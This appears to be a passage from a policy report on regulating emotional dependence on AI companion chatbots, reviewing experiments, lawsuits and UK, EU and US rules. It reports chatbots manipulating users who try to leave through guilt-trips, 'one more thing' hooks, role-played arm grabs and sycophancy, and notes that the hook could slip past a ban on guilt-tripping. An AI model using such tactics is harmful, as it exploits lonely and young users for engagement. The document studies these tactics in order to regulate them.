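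The strongest evidence for a behavior rule concerns how companion apps respond to goodbyes. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's character and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to goodbyes were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

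The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random, then could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
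|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: it wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The hook worked best, and people were no more inclined to quit the app over it than over a neutral farewell, so companies are unlikely to lose customers by using it. The hook would also be an effective way around a ban on guilt-tripping, since it kept people in the conversation more than twice as long as the needy plea did.

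But participants spent some of that extra time trying to leave. The researchers read about 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were being polite. The chatbot's replies seemed to prolong conversations by provoking curiosity and anger, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment played a part.

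A further experiment with 1,160 adults found that the hook was as effective after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't depend on an established relationship. A regulator could therefore test it easily, but for the same reason the result reveals little about dependence, which develops over time. The researchers did not check whether participants used chatbots more the following week.

A rule about goodbyes would cover only some conversation endings, since many people close the app without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of logs. But the share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations, so the rule would apply most often to the most engaged users.

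There is good evidence that certain replies prolong adults' sessions, but the experiments included no minors. Curiosity and politeness presumably keep teenagers talking too, though the effect could be larger or smaller than in adults.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Fang and colleagues asked adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

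People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less socially active, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The association was strongest for dependence. Its regression coefficient was 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. These differences are small, and most participants weren't dependent. On average, they chatted for 5.3 minutes a day and scored 1.45 out of 5 for dependence after the first week. Phang and colleagues found the clearest increases in dependence among the heaviest users.

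The researchers randomized the type of chatbot but let participants decide how long to use it, so the trial's findings about length of use are no better than a survey's at showing cause. Adjusting for earlier loneliness addresses the simplest form of reverse causation, in which people who are already lonely use chatbots more, but it can't account for events during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week, that make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

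Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the model's influence from events in users' lives with such data.

Longer-term evidence has similar problems. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and reported lower wellbeing. The link between intense use and time with people was modest (a standardized coefficient of −0.17, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

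Engagement at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The two were linked only through engagement at the second survey, when the researchers also measured wellbeing and time with others. People may therefore have turned to chatbots because they were unhappy or had fewer people to see. The heaviest users at the start were also less likely to return for the second survey, which could have biased the result in either direction. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, so even regular users do not necessarily continue for a year.

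There is fairly good evidence that heavy chatbot use is associated with loneliness in adults, though the association is small and the direction of causation is uncertain. The association could justify asking a company to look more closely at its heaviest users, but it is a weak basis for a time limit because nobody has shown that reducing chatbot use makes adults less lonely.

### Designs that increase attachment

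Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran probably the most useful experiment on design, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered an open model, Llama 3.1, with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity whose strength can be varied. Higher settings made the model joke, simulate emotion, claim life experiences and show an interest in the user, while lower settings made it cold and formal. The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

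The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached than the colder ones did. On 100-point scales, participants were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, relied on the chatbot about 3 points more, and were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

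Kirk and colleagues regard wanting something more while liking it less as an early sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would develop it. When the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics, they estimated one more for every 11 people.

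This is good evidence that a design can cause attachment, but not that it causes dependence. A person can show this pattern without losing control of their use or suffering harm, and the warmer models had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Sadness at parting rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye. The researchers took their last measurements at the end of the month, so the trial can't show whether the attachment lasted.

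A drafter would struggle to turn this result into a rule about behavior. The dial changed several traits at once, so nobody can tell whether the jokes, the simulated emotion or the invented life experiences mattered most. The moderate setting also produced more attachment than the strongest one, which put people off. A ban on extreme displays of affection would therefore not cover the setting that produced the most attachment.

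Kirk and colleagues also let some of the models remember earlier conversations, which had little effect on most outcomes. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, want regulators to cap memory in emotionally supportive conversations because they argue that it speeds up attachment. It may do so over a longer period, but the four-week trial gives the proposal little support. This is a problem for a code based on data protection, which can regulate stored memories more easily than warmth.

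Fang and colleagues' trial further complicates the case against humanlike design. After controlling for time spent, people who used the expressive voice were less dependent than those who used text (a coefficient of −0.11), and people assigned personal topics were less dependent than those who could talk about anything. But people who used the expressive voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and controlling for time hides any harm the voice did by keeping them chatting longer. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed an early rise.

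The choice of measure can even reverse the apparent result. Using the same trial, Shi and colleagues looked at whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%, while people assigned non-personal topics hardly changed. So the group with lower dependence scores moved further towards AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which also draws on the trial, reports that preferences shift even when people did not choose to talk to an AI. But a stated preference is not the same as dependence, and people don't always act on it.

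A code could name sycophancy more easily than warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use none. At the end, participants assigned to the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family over AI.

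Both differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and participants spent no less time with other people. The researchers didn't show that anyone became dependent. In a separate test, 55% of 500 participants chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep flattering people.

Suh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2024, in which researchers assigned 89 adults to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day. After five weeks, these participants felt more attached to the chatbot but reported no more dependence than before.

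A year later, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 people from that study, including some from its comparison group. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI, whether practical or emotional, now reported more problematic use. Using AI for emotional purposes explained more of this link than frequency of use did, which is another reason to doubt that people at risk can be identified by counting hours of use. But the researchers measured problematic use only in the final survey, so some participants may have had the problem from the start.

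None of these trials assigned people to a chatbot for more than five weeks. The claim that a design causes lasting dependence in adults is therefore unproven, though Kirk and colleagues' results make it plausible. The trials that measured attachment also used 2024 models, which companies have since replaced with far more capable ones.

### Whether chatbots help lonely people

The evidence of benefits has many of the same weaknesses. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial were on average slightly less lonely after a month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain the change. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Suh and colleagues describe that relief as temporary. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt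 better immediately after talking to a warmer model, but the effect faded over the month and didn't improve their social health.

Relief and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on companion users that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. A single survey can't show whether the chatbot made these people less lonely or whether they were less lonely to begin with. If the chatbot did help, a rule that takes it away could hurt them.

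A trial also needs a sensible comparison. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day or to play word games. Four weeks after the 21-day trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Companion chatbots could still do more harm, since a habit of playing word games is usually harmless, but the result is a reason not to treat every return visit as a sign of dependence.

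### Evidence about teenagers

All of these trials studied adults. Much of the evidence about teenagers comes from what they write about themselves. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from people aged 13 to 17. The writers described comfort, practice for difficult conversations and a chance to explore their identity. They also described emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people and trouble at school. Their attachment often involved role-play and the chatbot's memory, and outages or model changes could feel like losing someone.

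These accounts can suggest behaviors worth testing, but they can't show how common dependence is. The researchers selected posts partly by searching for words about attachment, distress and overuse, so contented users were less likely to appear. A language model estimated the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of parents and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, it was right about 91% of the time but missed about a quarter of the posts it should have included.

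*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a qualitative study of companion users, describes one way dependence may develop. Participants disclosed a problem, received support, and then expressed dependence on the chatbot. If dependence usually develops this way, it would be hard to prevent with a rule about chatbot behavior, because the step before it is a kind reply to someone in trouble, which few people would want a code to forbid.

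Teenagers may be more vulnerable than adults. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of research and expert opinion, argues that adolescents learn social skills partly through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, which an agreeable chatbot removes. It also cites research in which teenagers preferred a more relational chatbot, especially if they were anxious or had poor relationships with family and friends. That preference is another source of reverse causation, since the teenagers who choose the warmest chatbots may already be the loneliest. The paper acknowledges that research on long-term effects lags behind the products.

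For minors, the claim about lasting dependence rests on personal accounts and developmental theory, and even the claim about prolonged sessions relies on experiments with adults. Better evidence may come slowly, because few ethics committees would let researchers have a lonely 14-year-old use a manipulative chatbot for a year. Researchers could instead study what happens when a company removes a feature for some young users before others. A regulator that didn't want to wait for that evidence would have to act as a precaution, as the ICO did on addictive features.

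### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

There is only indirect evidence on whether reminding users that they are talking to a machine reduces dependence, and it is not very encouraging. Reminders are attractive as a remedy because they are cheap and easy to check. Shi and colleagues note that California's SB 243 already requires disclosure when a reasonable person could be misled.

Reminding users that an AI is artificial can correct a mistaken belief, but many attached users don't hold one. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users who knew their companion was artificial could still feel guilt, obligation, grief or distress. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, most participants still believed after a month that AI isn't conscious, yet the warmer models made people more attached.

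Labeling a chatbot as AI may still have some effect. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that AI can help people feel heard, but less so when it is labeled as AI. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, feeling understood accounted for more than half of the shift towards taking advice from the sycophantic chatbot. A label that weakened this feeling might therefore reduce reliance, though it would probably also reduce the comfort people get from the conversation.

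Reminders could also make matters worse. Someone who talks to a chatbot because they have no one else may find it painful to be told that it isn't a person. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A reminder might even deepen attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who could judge them, so being reminded of this could encourage them to disclose more. Both arguments are plausible, but they are based on how people describe their use, not on a trial of reminders.

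The effect of reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person probably depends on timing and wording. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that companies asked how often a chatbot should remind young users. A large provider could help answer that by varying its reminders at random and following users' wellbeing for several months. Until there is such a study, a notice at the start of a chat is easier to defend than one that repeats throughout, because it tells users what they are talking to without interrupting someone in distress.

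## The legal duty a chatbot code could rest on

A code explains a duty that another law imposes, so a code on emotional dependence needs a law that treats dependence as a harm, or at least forbids the conduct that may cause it. UK drafters could use data protection law or online safety law. American families have sued under product liability law, and some academics propose that chatbot companies should owe their users a general duty of care.

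| Legal basis | Whom it reaches | Harm it recognizes | Who enforces it | What the enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fairness | Companies that use personal data | Unfair use of data, including use that harms a child's wellbeing | ICO | That the company used the data unfairly |
| Online safety law | Some chatbots now, more after new regulations | Mainly illegal content and harm to children | Ofcom | That the company failed to assess or reduce a risk the law covers |
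| Product liability | Makers of products | Injury or death, in the main | The injured person or their family | A defect, and that it caused the injury |
| General duty of care | Whichever companies Parliament chooses | Any foreseeable harm, potentially including dependence | A regulator, and perhaps users | That the company did not take reasonable steps |

The fairness principle behind the children's code can cover a chatbot's plea that exploits loneliness a child has confided, but probably not a stock plea that uses no personal data. The alternatives avoid this limit but have other gaps.

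### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, and Ofcom enforces it. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act applies to a chatbot if it, or the service it belongs to, lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or publishes pornography. A chatbot that does none of these falls outside the Act, regardless of how it treats people.

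Suppose two companion apps offer the same character with the same memory, and both plead with users who try to leave, but only one can search the web for football results. The Act would cover only that one. Ofcom ran into this problem in 2026 when it investigated X over sexualized images created by the chatbot Grok. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

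Even for chatbots within its scope, the Act does little about dependence. Ofcom's recommended measures against the risks of generative AI include swift removal of illegal posts, age checks and an accessible complaints process. A chatbot's plea for a user to stay is legal, and the user will have read it before a moderator could remove it. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, whose companion app had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK. But the case concerns age checks for pornography, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

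Ofcom's research covers more than it has the power to regulate. *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper published on 24 November 2026, examines how people in the UK engage with AI companions and what that could mean for online safety, but it places no obligations on companies. Ofcom had already explained that it can act only on harms the Act covers, and that any change to its powers is up to government and Parliament.

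### What Parliament added in 2026

Parliament passed two relevant laws in April 2026, described in Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers require online services to restrict children's access to a whole service or particular features.

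The government opened a consultation on how to use the Crime and Policing Act power on 8 December 2026. It closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are to follow later that year. The government is asking which AI services the Online Safety Act should cover and what they should have to do. Providers would have to assess the risk that their service produces illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or encouragement of suicide, and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine providers that don't comply up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

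The government's announcement does not mention dependence. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport notes that chatbots talk to one person in private, "often for hours at a time", but only to explain why harm is hard to spot. Respondents could still raise dependence, but regulations made under a power over illegal content could hardly forbid a chatbot from saying "I'll be lonely without you".

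The proposals might help indirectly. A company assessing whether its chatbot could encourage suicide would have good reason to test long, emotional conversations, and might then redesign how the chatbot handles them. Once Ofcom supervises standalone chatbots, Parliament could also add a duty on dependence without creating a new regime. Neither effect would give a code on dependence a legal basis now.

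The children's legislation looks more promising because its power over features extends beyond illegal content. Before the government's spring consultation on children's online lives, Diciu reported for the radio station LBC that the consultation was expected to examine "emotionally dependent relationships" with chatbots. Its options for children's use of chatbots included minimum ages, restrictions on features and time limits.

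The government's main announcements on chatbots have been about sexual content. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's July 2026 response, *Growing up in the online world*, confirms a plan to keep under-18s off chatbots that primarily offer sexualized content and to stop other chatbots from offering sexual role-play to under-18s. It also promises further action on AI chatbots. The law firm CMS reports criticism that a ban aimed at sexual or romantic chatbots may miss general companion apps that foster dependence.

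The same response goes further on prolonged use of social media. Unless users change the settings, services will have to block access and mute notifications for 16- and 17-year-olds between midnight and 6am, and turn off autoplay and personalized feeds for them at all times. Ministers could presumably treat a companion app's "I miss you!" notifications similarly. It is less clear whether a model's tendency to plead counts as a "feature". It probably does if the company wrote the plea into the app, but if the model composes one unprompted, the company could argue that there is no feature to switch off. The power also protects only children.

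In *Children Online*, the technology trade association techUK accepts that emotional dependence is a real risk but wants new duties to apply only to companion services. It argues that AI features embedded in other products pose different risks. That is fair for a spreadsheet's built-in helper, but the best-known lawsuit over dependence concerns a general assistant.

### Suing over a chatbot's design

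Adam Raine, a high school student, began using ChatGPT for homework and later had long, late-night conversations with it about suicidal thoughts. He then took his own life. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that the company built an emotionally responsive chatbot to maximize engagement, and that this design encouraged the dependence that led to his death, according to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*. They later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards months before he died, and that it had directed the model to "help the user feel heard" and to "never end the conversation" during discussions of self-harm.

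This is a design-defect theory. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. A claimant can often show a defect by proving that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable danger. The theory applies whether or not the chatbot searches the web or uses personal data. Under it, an instruction never to end a conversation is a design choice, like leaving a guard off a saw.

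*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, tested part of the theory. Judge Conway let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it. A chatbot's manipulative goodbye could be treated as either a defect or expression, so the speech defense would come up again. Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death.

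A claim about dependence alone would be harder to win. Both families sued over a death, and courts are generally reluctant to award damages for emotional harm without physical injury. Someone who has drifted away from friends because of a chatbot may have no claim at all. Causation would also be hard to prove, because no experiment has shown that a particular chatbot behavior causes lasting dependence. The evidence that an alternative design is possible is better. In De Freitas and colleagues' tests, the wellbeing app Flourish never replied manipulatively to a goodbye, so a competitor could hardly argue that such replies were unavoidable.

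Some scholars think the law can be extended to cover these harms. Columbia University cites work by Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, showing that product liability has long adapted to new technologies by holding manufacturers responsible for foreseeable harm. Clare Huntington of Columbia builds on that work but argues that the law must also account for the continuing relationship between the user and the chatbot. Malpractice law, which protects therapy patients, doesn't apply because companion chatbots aren't therapists.

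Huntington would borrow principles from family law, which protects people from abuse in intimate relationships where one side has more power. Companies would have to disclose that the emotion is simulated, make it possible for users to disengage, and prevent manipulative or coercive intimacy. Her question of whether users can detach is close to the one a code would need to address, but a regulator would still have to turn it into something a company could test.

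Liability is a poor sole basis for a code because it depends on someone getting hurt and then having the money and stamina to sue. A settlement may compensate the family, but the next designer learns very little from it. But a code with the same legal status as the children's code could make lawsuits more useful, because claimants in UK courts could cite it as a published account of good design.

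Consumer law lets a regulator act without waiting for an injured person to sue. It forbids misleading and unfair commercial practices, which could include a chatbot's claim that it will suffer if the user leaves. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, has been investigating the effects of AI companions on children. In Europe, Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, wants the EU's planned consumer law on digital fairness to address the incentives behind chatbots funded by advertising. Consumer law is better suited to a subscription app that sends users pleading messages when they try to cancel than to a free chatbot that users find hard to leave only because it is pleasant.

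### The case for a general duty of care

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) argues that rules aimed at listed risks will always miss something. It compares Australia's online safety code, the companion chatbot laws of New York and California, and OpenAI's own policies. Their measures include age limits, content filters, steps to prevent unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and reporting and other forms of accountability. The paper recommends combining all these measures but concludes that doing so would still leave the company's power over the user largely intact.

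A chatbot company decides how affectionate its chatbot is and when its personality changes. The company profits from the attention and personal data that intimacy brings, while users and their families are harmed if the relationship goes wrong. Fraser and colleagues point out that many areas of law, from employment to consumer protection, already impose duties on those who benefit from other people's reliance. They want chatbot companies to have a similar duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests.

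One of their examples supports the argument about power particularly well. Some users reported a sense of loss when OpenAI reduced the simulated emotion and personality that had marked GPT-4o, and Replika's attempt to deal with overdependence had similar results. A list of forbidden chatbot behaviors would not have covered this harm, because the harm came from removing behavior that such a list might well forbid.

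But the example also shows why an open duty is hard to follow. If a designer leaves a warm chatbot as it is, more users may become dependent, but if she makes it cooler, those already attached may be distressed. A duty to act in users' best interests could support either choice. She would probably ask a lawyer, who couldn't tell her which one the duty requires.

Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object that they can't know the extent of their liability. They report that similar pressure shaped the Online Safety Act, which began as a plan for a broad duty of care and became a set of fairly specific rules. Companies that follow those rules are protected from liability, which Fraser and colleagues call "risk regulation by another name". They suggest limiting an open duty through established legal ideas such as reasonableness. But courts would need years of cases to work out what reasonableness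 means for chatbots, and the products change within months.

Specific rules have critics too. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the Online Safety Act is already too prescriptive, and expects that extending it to chatbots would require tailored rules, making it more complex. In the United States, a penalty for breaching an open duty would also invite the kind of vagueness challenge that blocked parts of California's design code.

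Fraser and colleagues' argument for a duty of care is persuasive about the weakness of lists but less persuasive as a complete plan, and they leave the full theory of the duty to later work. They also offer no evidence that such a duty would reduce dependence, though that evidence would be hard to get before any country has tried one.

### How a code could give the duty content

A statutory design code could supply much of the missing guidance. Parliament would require chatbot companies to take reasonable steps to avoid fostering harmful dependence, and a regulator to write a code explaining what those steps are. The cautious designer could then look up what to do in the code, which might, for example, call for major personality changes to be introduced gradually and with notice, as Fraser and colleagues recommend for restrictions on access.

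Suppose one standard requires a chatbot to accept a goodbye without pressing the user to stay, and the explanatory text gives guilt-tripping as an example. If a company's chatbot guilt-tripped users, the regulator would consider that departure from the code when deciding whether the company had acted reasonably. The company could still justify an exception, such as a chatbot that keeps talking because the user has just mentioned suicide. A competitor whose chatbot used a tantalizing question instead would not be excused merely because the code didn't list that tactic. The regulator could ask for the competitor's product tests to see whether it knew that the question kept people chatting.

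The UK's Department for Education has shown that officials can write such guidance in enough detail. Its standards for AI products in schools tell developers to avoid phrases that could isolate users, such as "No one else will understand", according to CMS. A tester can look for that sentence, but a chatbot could convey the same idea in other words, so the broader duty would still be needed to cover paraphrases.

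Parliament would have to decide how much protection a company gets by following the code. Full protection, as under the Online Safety Act, gives companies certainty but also a reason to do the minimum. Fraser and colleagues don't want box-ticking to be enough to satisfy the duty. The children's code is closer to what they want, since following it helps a company show that it complied with the law but doesn't prove it. That seems the better model for chatbots, although a company could then follow every standard and still face an investigation.

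The duty would achieve little until the code was ready. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs in October 2026 that "until you have the code you cannot measure the response against it", and that enforcement has to follow (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He described a year and a half of writing codes for online safety. Ofcom would be a natural choice to write the chatbot code too, given its powers over online services and its research on companions. But it would need a new Act first if the code were to protect adults as well as children.

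Even a well-drafted duty would leave the regulator free to pursue the easiest cases. The ICO has always had a broad fairness principle to enforce, but its fines have mostly been for problems with age checks and missing paperwork. Parliament could reduce that risk by making a few of the clearest behavior rules directly binding. The regulator could then penalize a company whose chatbot tries to keep users talking after they say goodbye, without first proving that the company acted unreasonably.

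## How laws have worded rules against dependence

The European Commission has proposed banning chatbot designs likely to make children emotionally dependent. Washington State has passed a law against specific techniques, such as acting lonely when a child tries to leave. Australia relies mostly on industry codes under which companies assess risks to children. The first approach regulates outcomes, the second behavior and the third process, so the same chatbot could satisfy one rule while breaking another.

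Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a case that shows the differences. A child tells a companion chatbot about feeling lonely. The next day the chatbot mentions the loneliness, says "I missed you" and promises that it will always be around. Whenever the child feels that nobody understands, the chatbot invites the child to talk again. None of these messages looks harmful by itself, but over weeks or months the child may come to rely on the chatbot at the expense of other people.

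| Rule | Type | What it requires | Who is protected | Trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Outcome, plus process duties | No simulated relationships "likely to create emotional dependencies" | Minors | Minors can access the chatbot, and the provider hasn't established that the user is an adult | Enforcement by the authorities that supervise the AI Act |
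| China's draft measures on human-like AI (2025) | Mixed | Dependence may not be a design goal, and users must be able to leave | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | The service simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally | Orders to correct, then suspension |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Behavior | "Reasonable measures" against manipulative techniques, with eight examples | Minors | The operator knows the user is a minor, or aims the chatbot at minors | Consumer protection lawsuits |
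| California's SB 243 | Behavior | A reminder every three hours to take a break | Minors | The operator knows the user is a minor | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's companion law | Behavior | A notice at the start and every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | All users | Use of an AI companion | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Australia's industry codes | Process | Assess and reduce the risk that children meet restricted content | Children | The service could expose children to such content | Up to A$49.5 million |

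### The EU's ban on designs likely to create dependency

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, covers social media, games and app stores as well as chatbots. The Commission is gathering feedback on it, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change the text. The EU's existing AI Act bans some manipulative practices, but Roeingh points out that its drafters weren't thinking of people who form relationships with chatbots.

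Under Article 14, providers of chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid features and behaviors that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A regulator would have to show that dependency was likely, though not that any child had become dependent. But no experiment has yet shown that a particular chatbot behavior causes lasting dependence, even in adults. The likelihood may also vary with age, since a design that hardly affects a 17-year-old could strongly affect a 10-year-old.

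Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the proposal in broader terms than its text supports. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports her as saying that chatbots could no longer play the role of "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads the text as leaving companionship legal and forbidding only the design choices that turn it into dependency. On that reading, a chatbot could comfort a lonely teenager every evening, as long as the comfort was unlikely to make the teenager dependent.

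The company whose chatbot told a child it had missed them would probably have to stop the chatbot from saying it missed anyone, promising always to be there, and inviting users to come back for comfort. To force those changes, a regulator would have to show the combined effect of these messages. The best evidence would be the company's own records of how children respond over several weeks. The company could answer that the research shows attachment in adults, and that people often say "I missed you" to one another.

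Rewording the greeting wouldn't make the company compliant, at least in principle, because Article 14 is about the effect, and "I kept thinking about what you told me" could have the same one. A more likely way to comply in form only would be to commission an expert report concluding that dependency is improbable, and change nothing.

The proposal gives social media companies more guidance. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Article 9 bars social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications designed to pull minors back, and features that take benefits away from users who don't return regularly. A designer can check a product against that list. A similarly concrete list for chatbots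 would settle easy cases such as the message "I missed you, come back soon," which is hardly different from a notification designed to pull a minor back.

Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models. A chatbot can seem like a friend without calling itself one, because training has made it consistently warm and agreeable. This gap is probably smaller than it sounds, because Article 14 covers the system's behavior, so the provider is responsible for a clingy reply whether it came from a script or from training. But many companion apps run on a model that another company trained, and the app's maker may only be able to filter the model's replies. An express duty could also require whoever trained the model to check whether the training had rewarded longer conversations.

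### The limit on memory

Article 14 would also bar a chatbot, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis of them, in later ones. The reasons given in Recital 32, part of the proposal's explanatory preamble, are that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction over time.

This rule is much easier to test than the ban on dependency. A tester can open a child's account, mention a quarrel with a friend, come back the next day and see whether the chatbot brings it up. The rule would stop the chatbot from mentioning the lonely child's loneliness of the day before, which is the most personal part of its appeal. The chatbot might still be able to say "I missed you!", because the company would argue that the date of a child's last visit isn't information from a conversation.

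Kirk and colleagues' trial gives little evidence that memory causes attachment. The rule still makes sense as a privacy measure, but it is not a proven remedy for dependence. It also has a drawback: a homework chatbot would lose its record of which kind of fraction a pupil keeps getting wrong.

The proposal makes an exception that allows a chatbot to use earlier information where that is necessary for safety. For example, a child might tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts one evening. Without that information the next morning, the chatbot might treat an ambiguous remark as harmless.

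The exception seems right, but a company could stretch it. Loneliness is arguably a risk to a child's safety, so the company might claim that its chatbot has to remember when a child is lonely. The company would also have to keep and analyze ordinary conversations to find the ones that matter for safety. A regulator could deal with the first problem by looking at how the chatbot uses the memory. It is a safety measure if the chatbot recalls that a child was lonely and suggests talking to an aunt, but not if it uses the memory to say "I missed you".

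Two other phrases could weaken the rule. "By default" suggests that someone may be able to switch memory on. If the child can do it with one tap, the chatbot could ask them to just after they have confided something, when refusing would feel unkind. The rule also applies between one interaction and the next, so a company might present months of chat as a single interaction. The final text should say who can turn memory on and when an interaction ends.

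### The same duties for companions and assistants

The proposal defines AI companions and general conversational chatbots separately but gives them the same duties. Roeingh finds it hard to predict where the boundary between the two categories falls, but concludes that the distinction has little legal significance. Olunrewaju observes in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that companionship is common on every kind of chatbot, including those built into social platforms.

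A survey of French teenagers offers some support for treating AI companions and general chatbots alike. YouGov questioned 970 people aged 11 to 17 in June 2026 for the think tank interface. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) reports that 59% of those who used companions felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general chatbots. A law that covered only companions would therefore have missed many of the teenagers with this complaint. Galissaire cautions that the figures aren't evidence of addiction.

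The duties are stricter for chatbots inside other products. A social network, video platform or game could not activate a chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and would have to make opting out easy. These are rules about settings, which the ICO has enforced most successfully. They would affect a chatbot placed in a messaging app, as Snap's My AI was.

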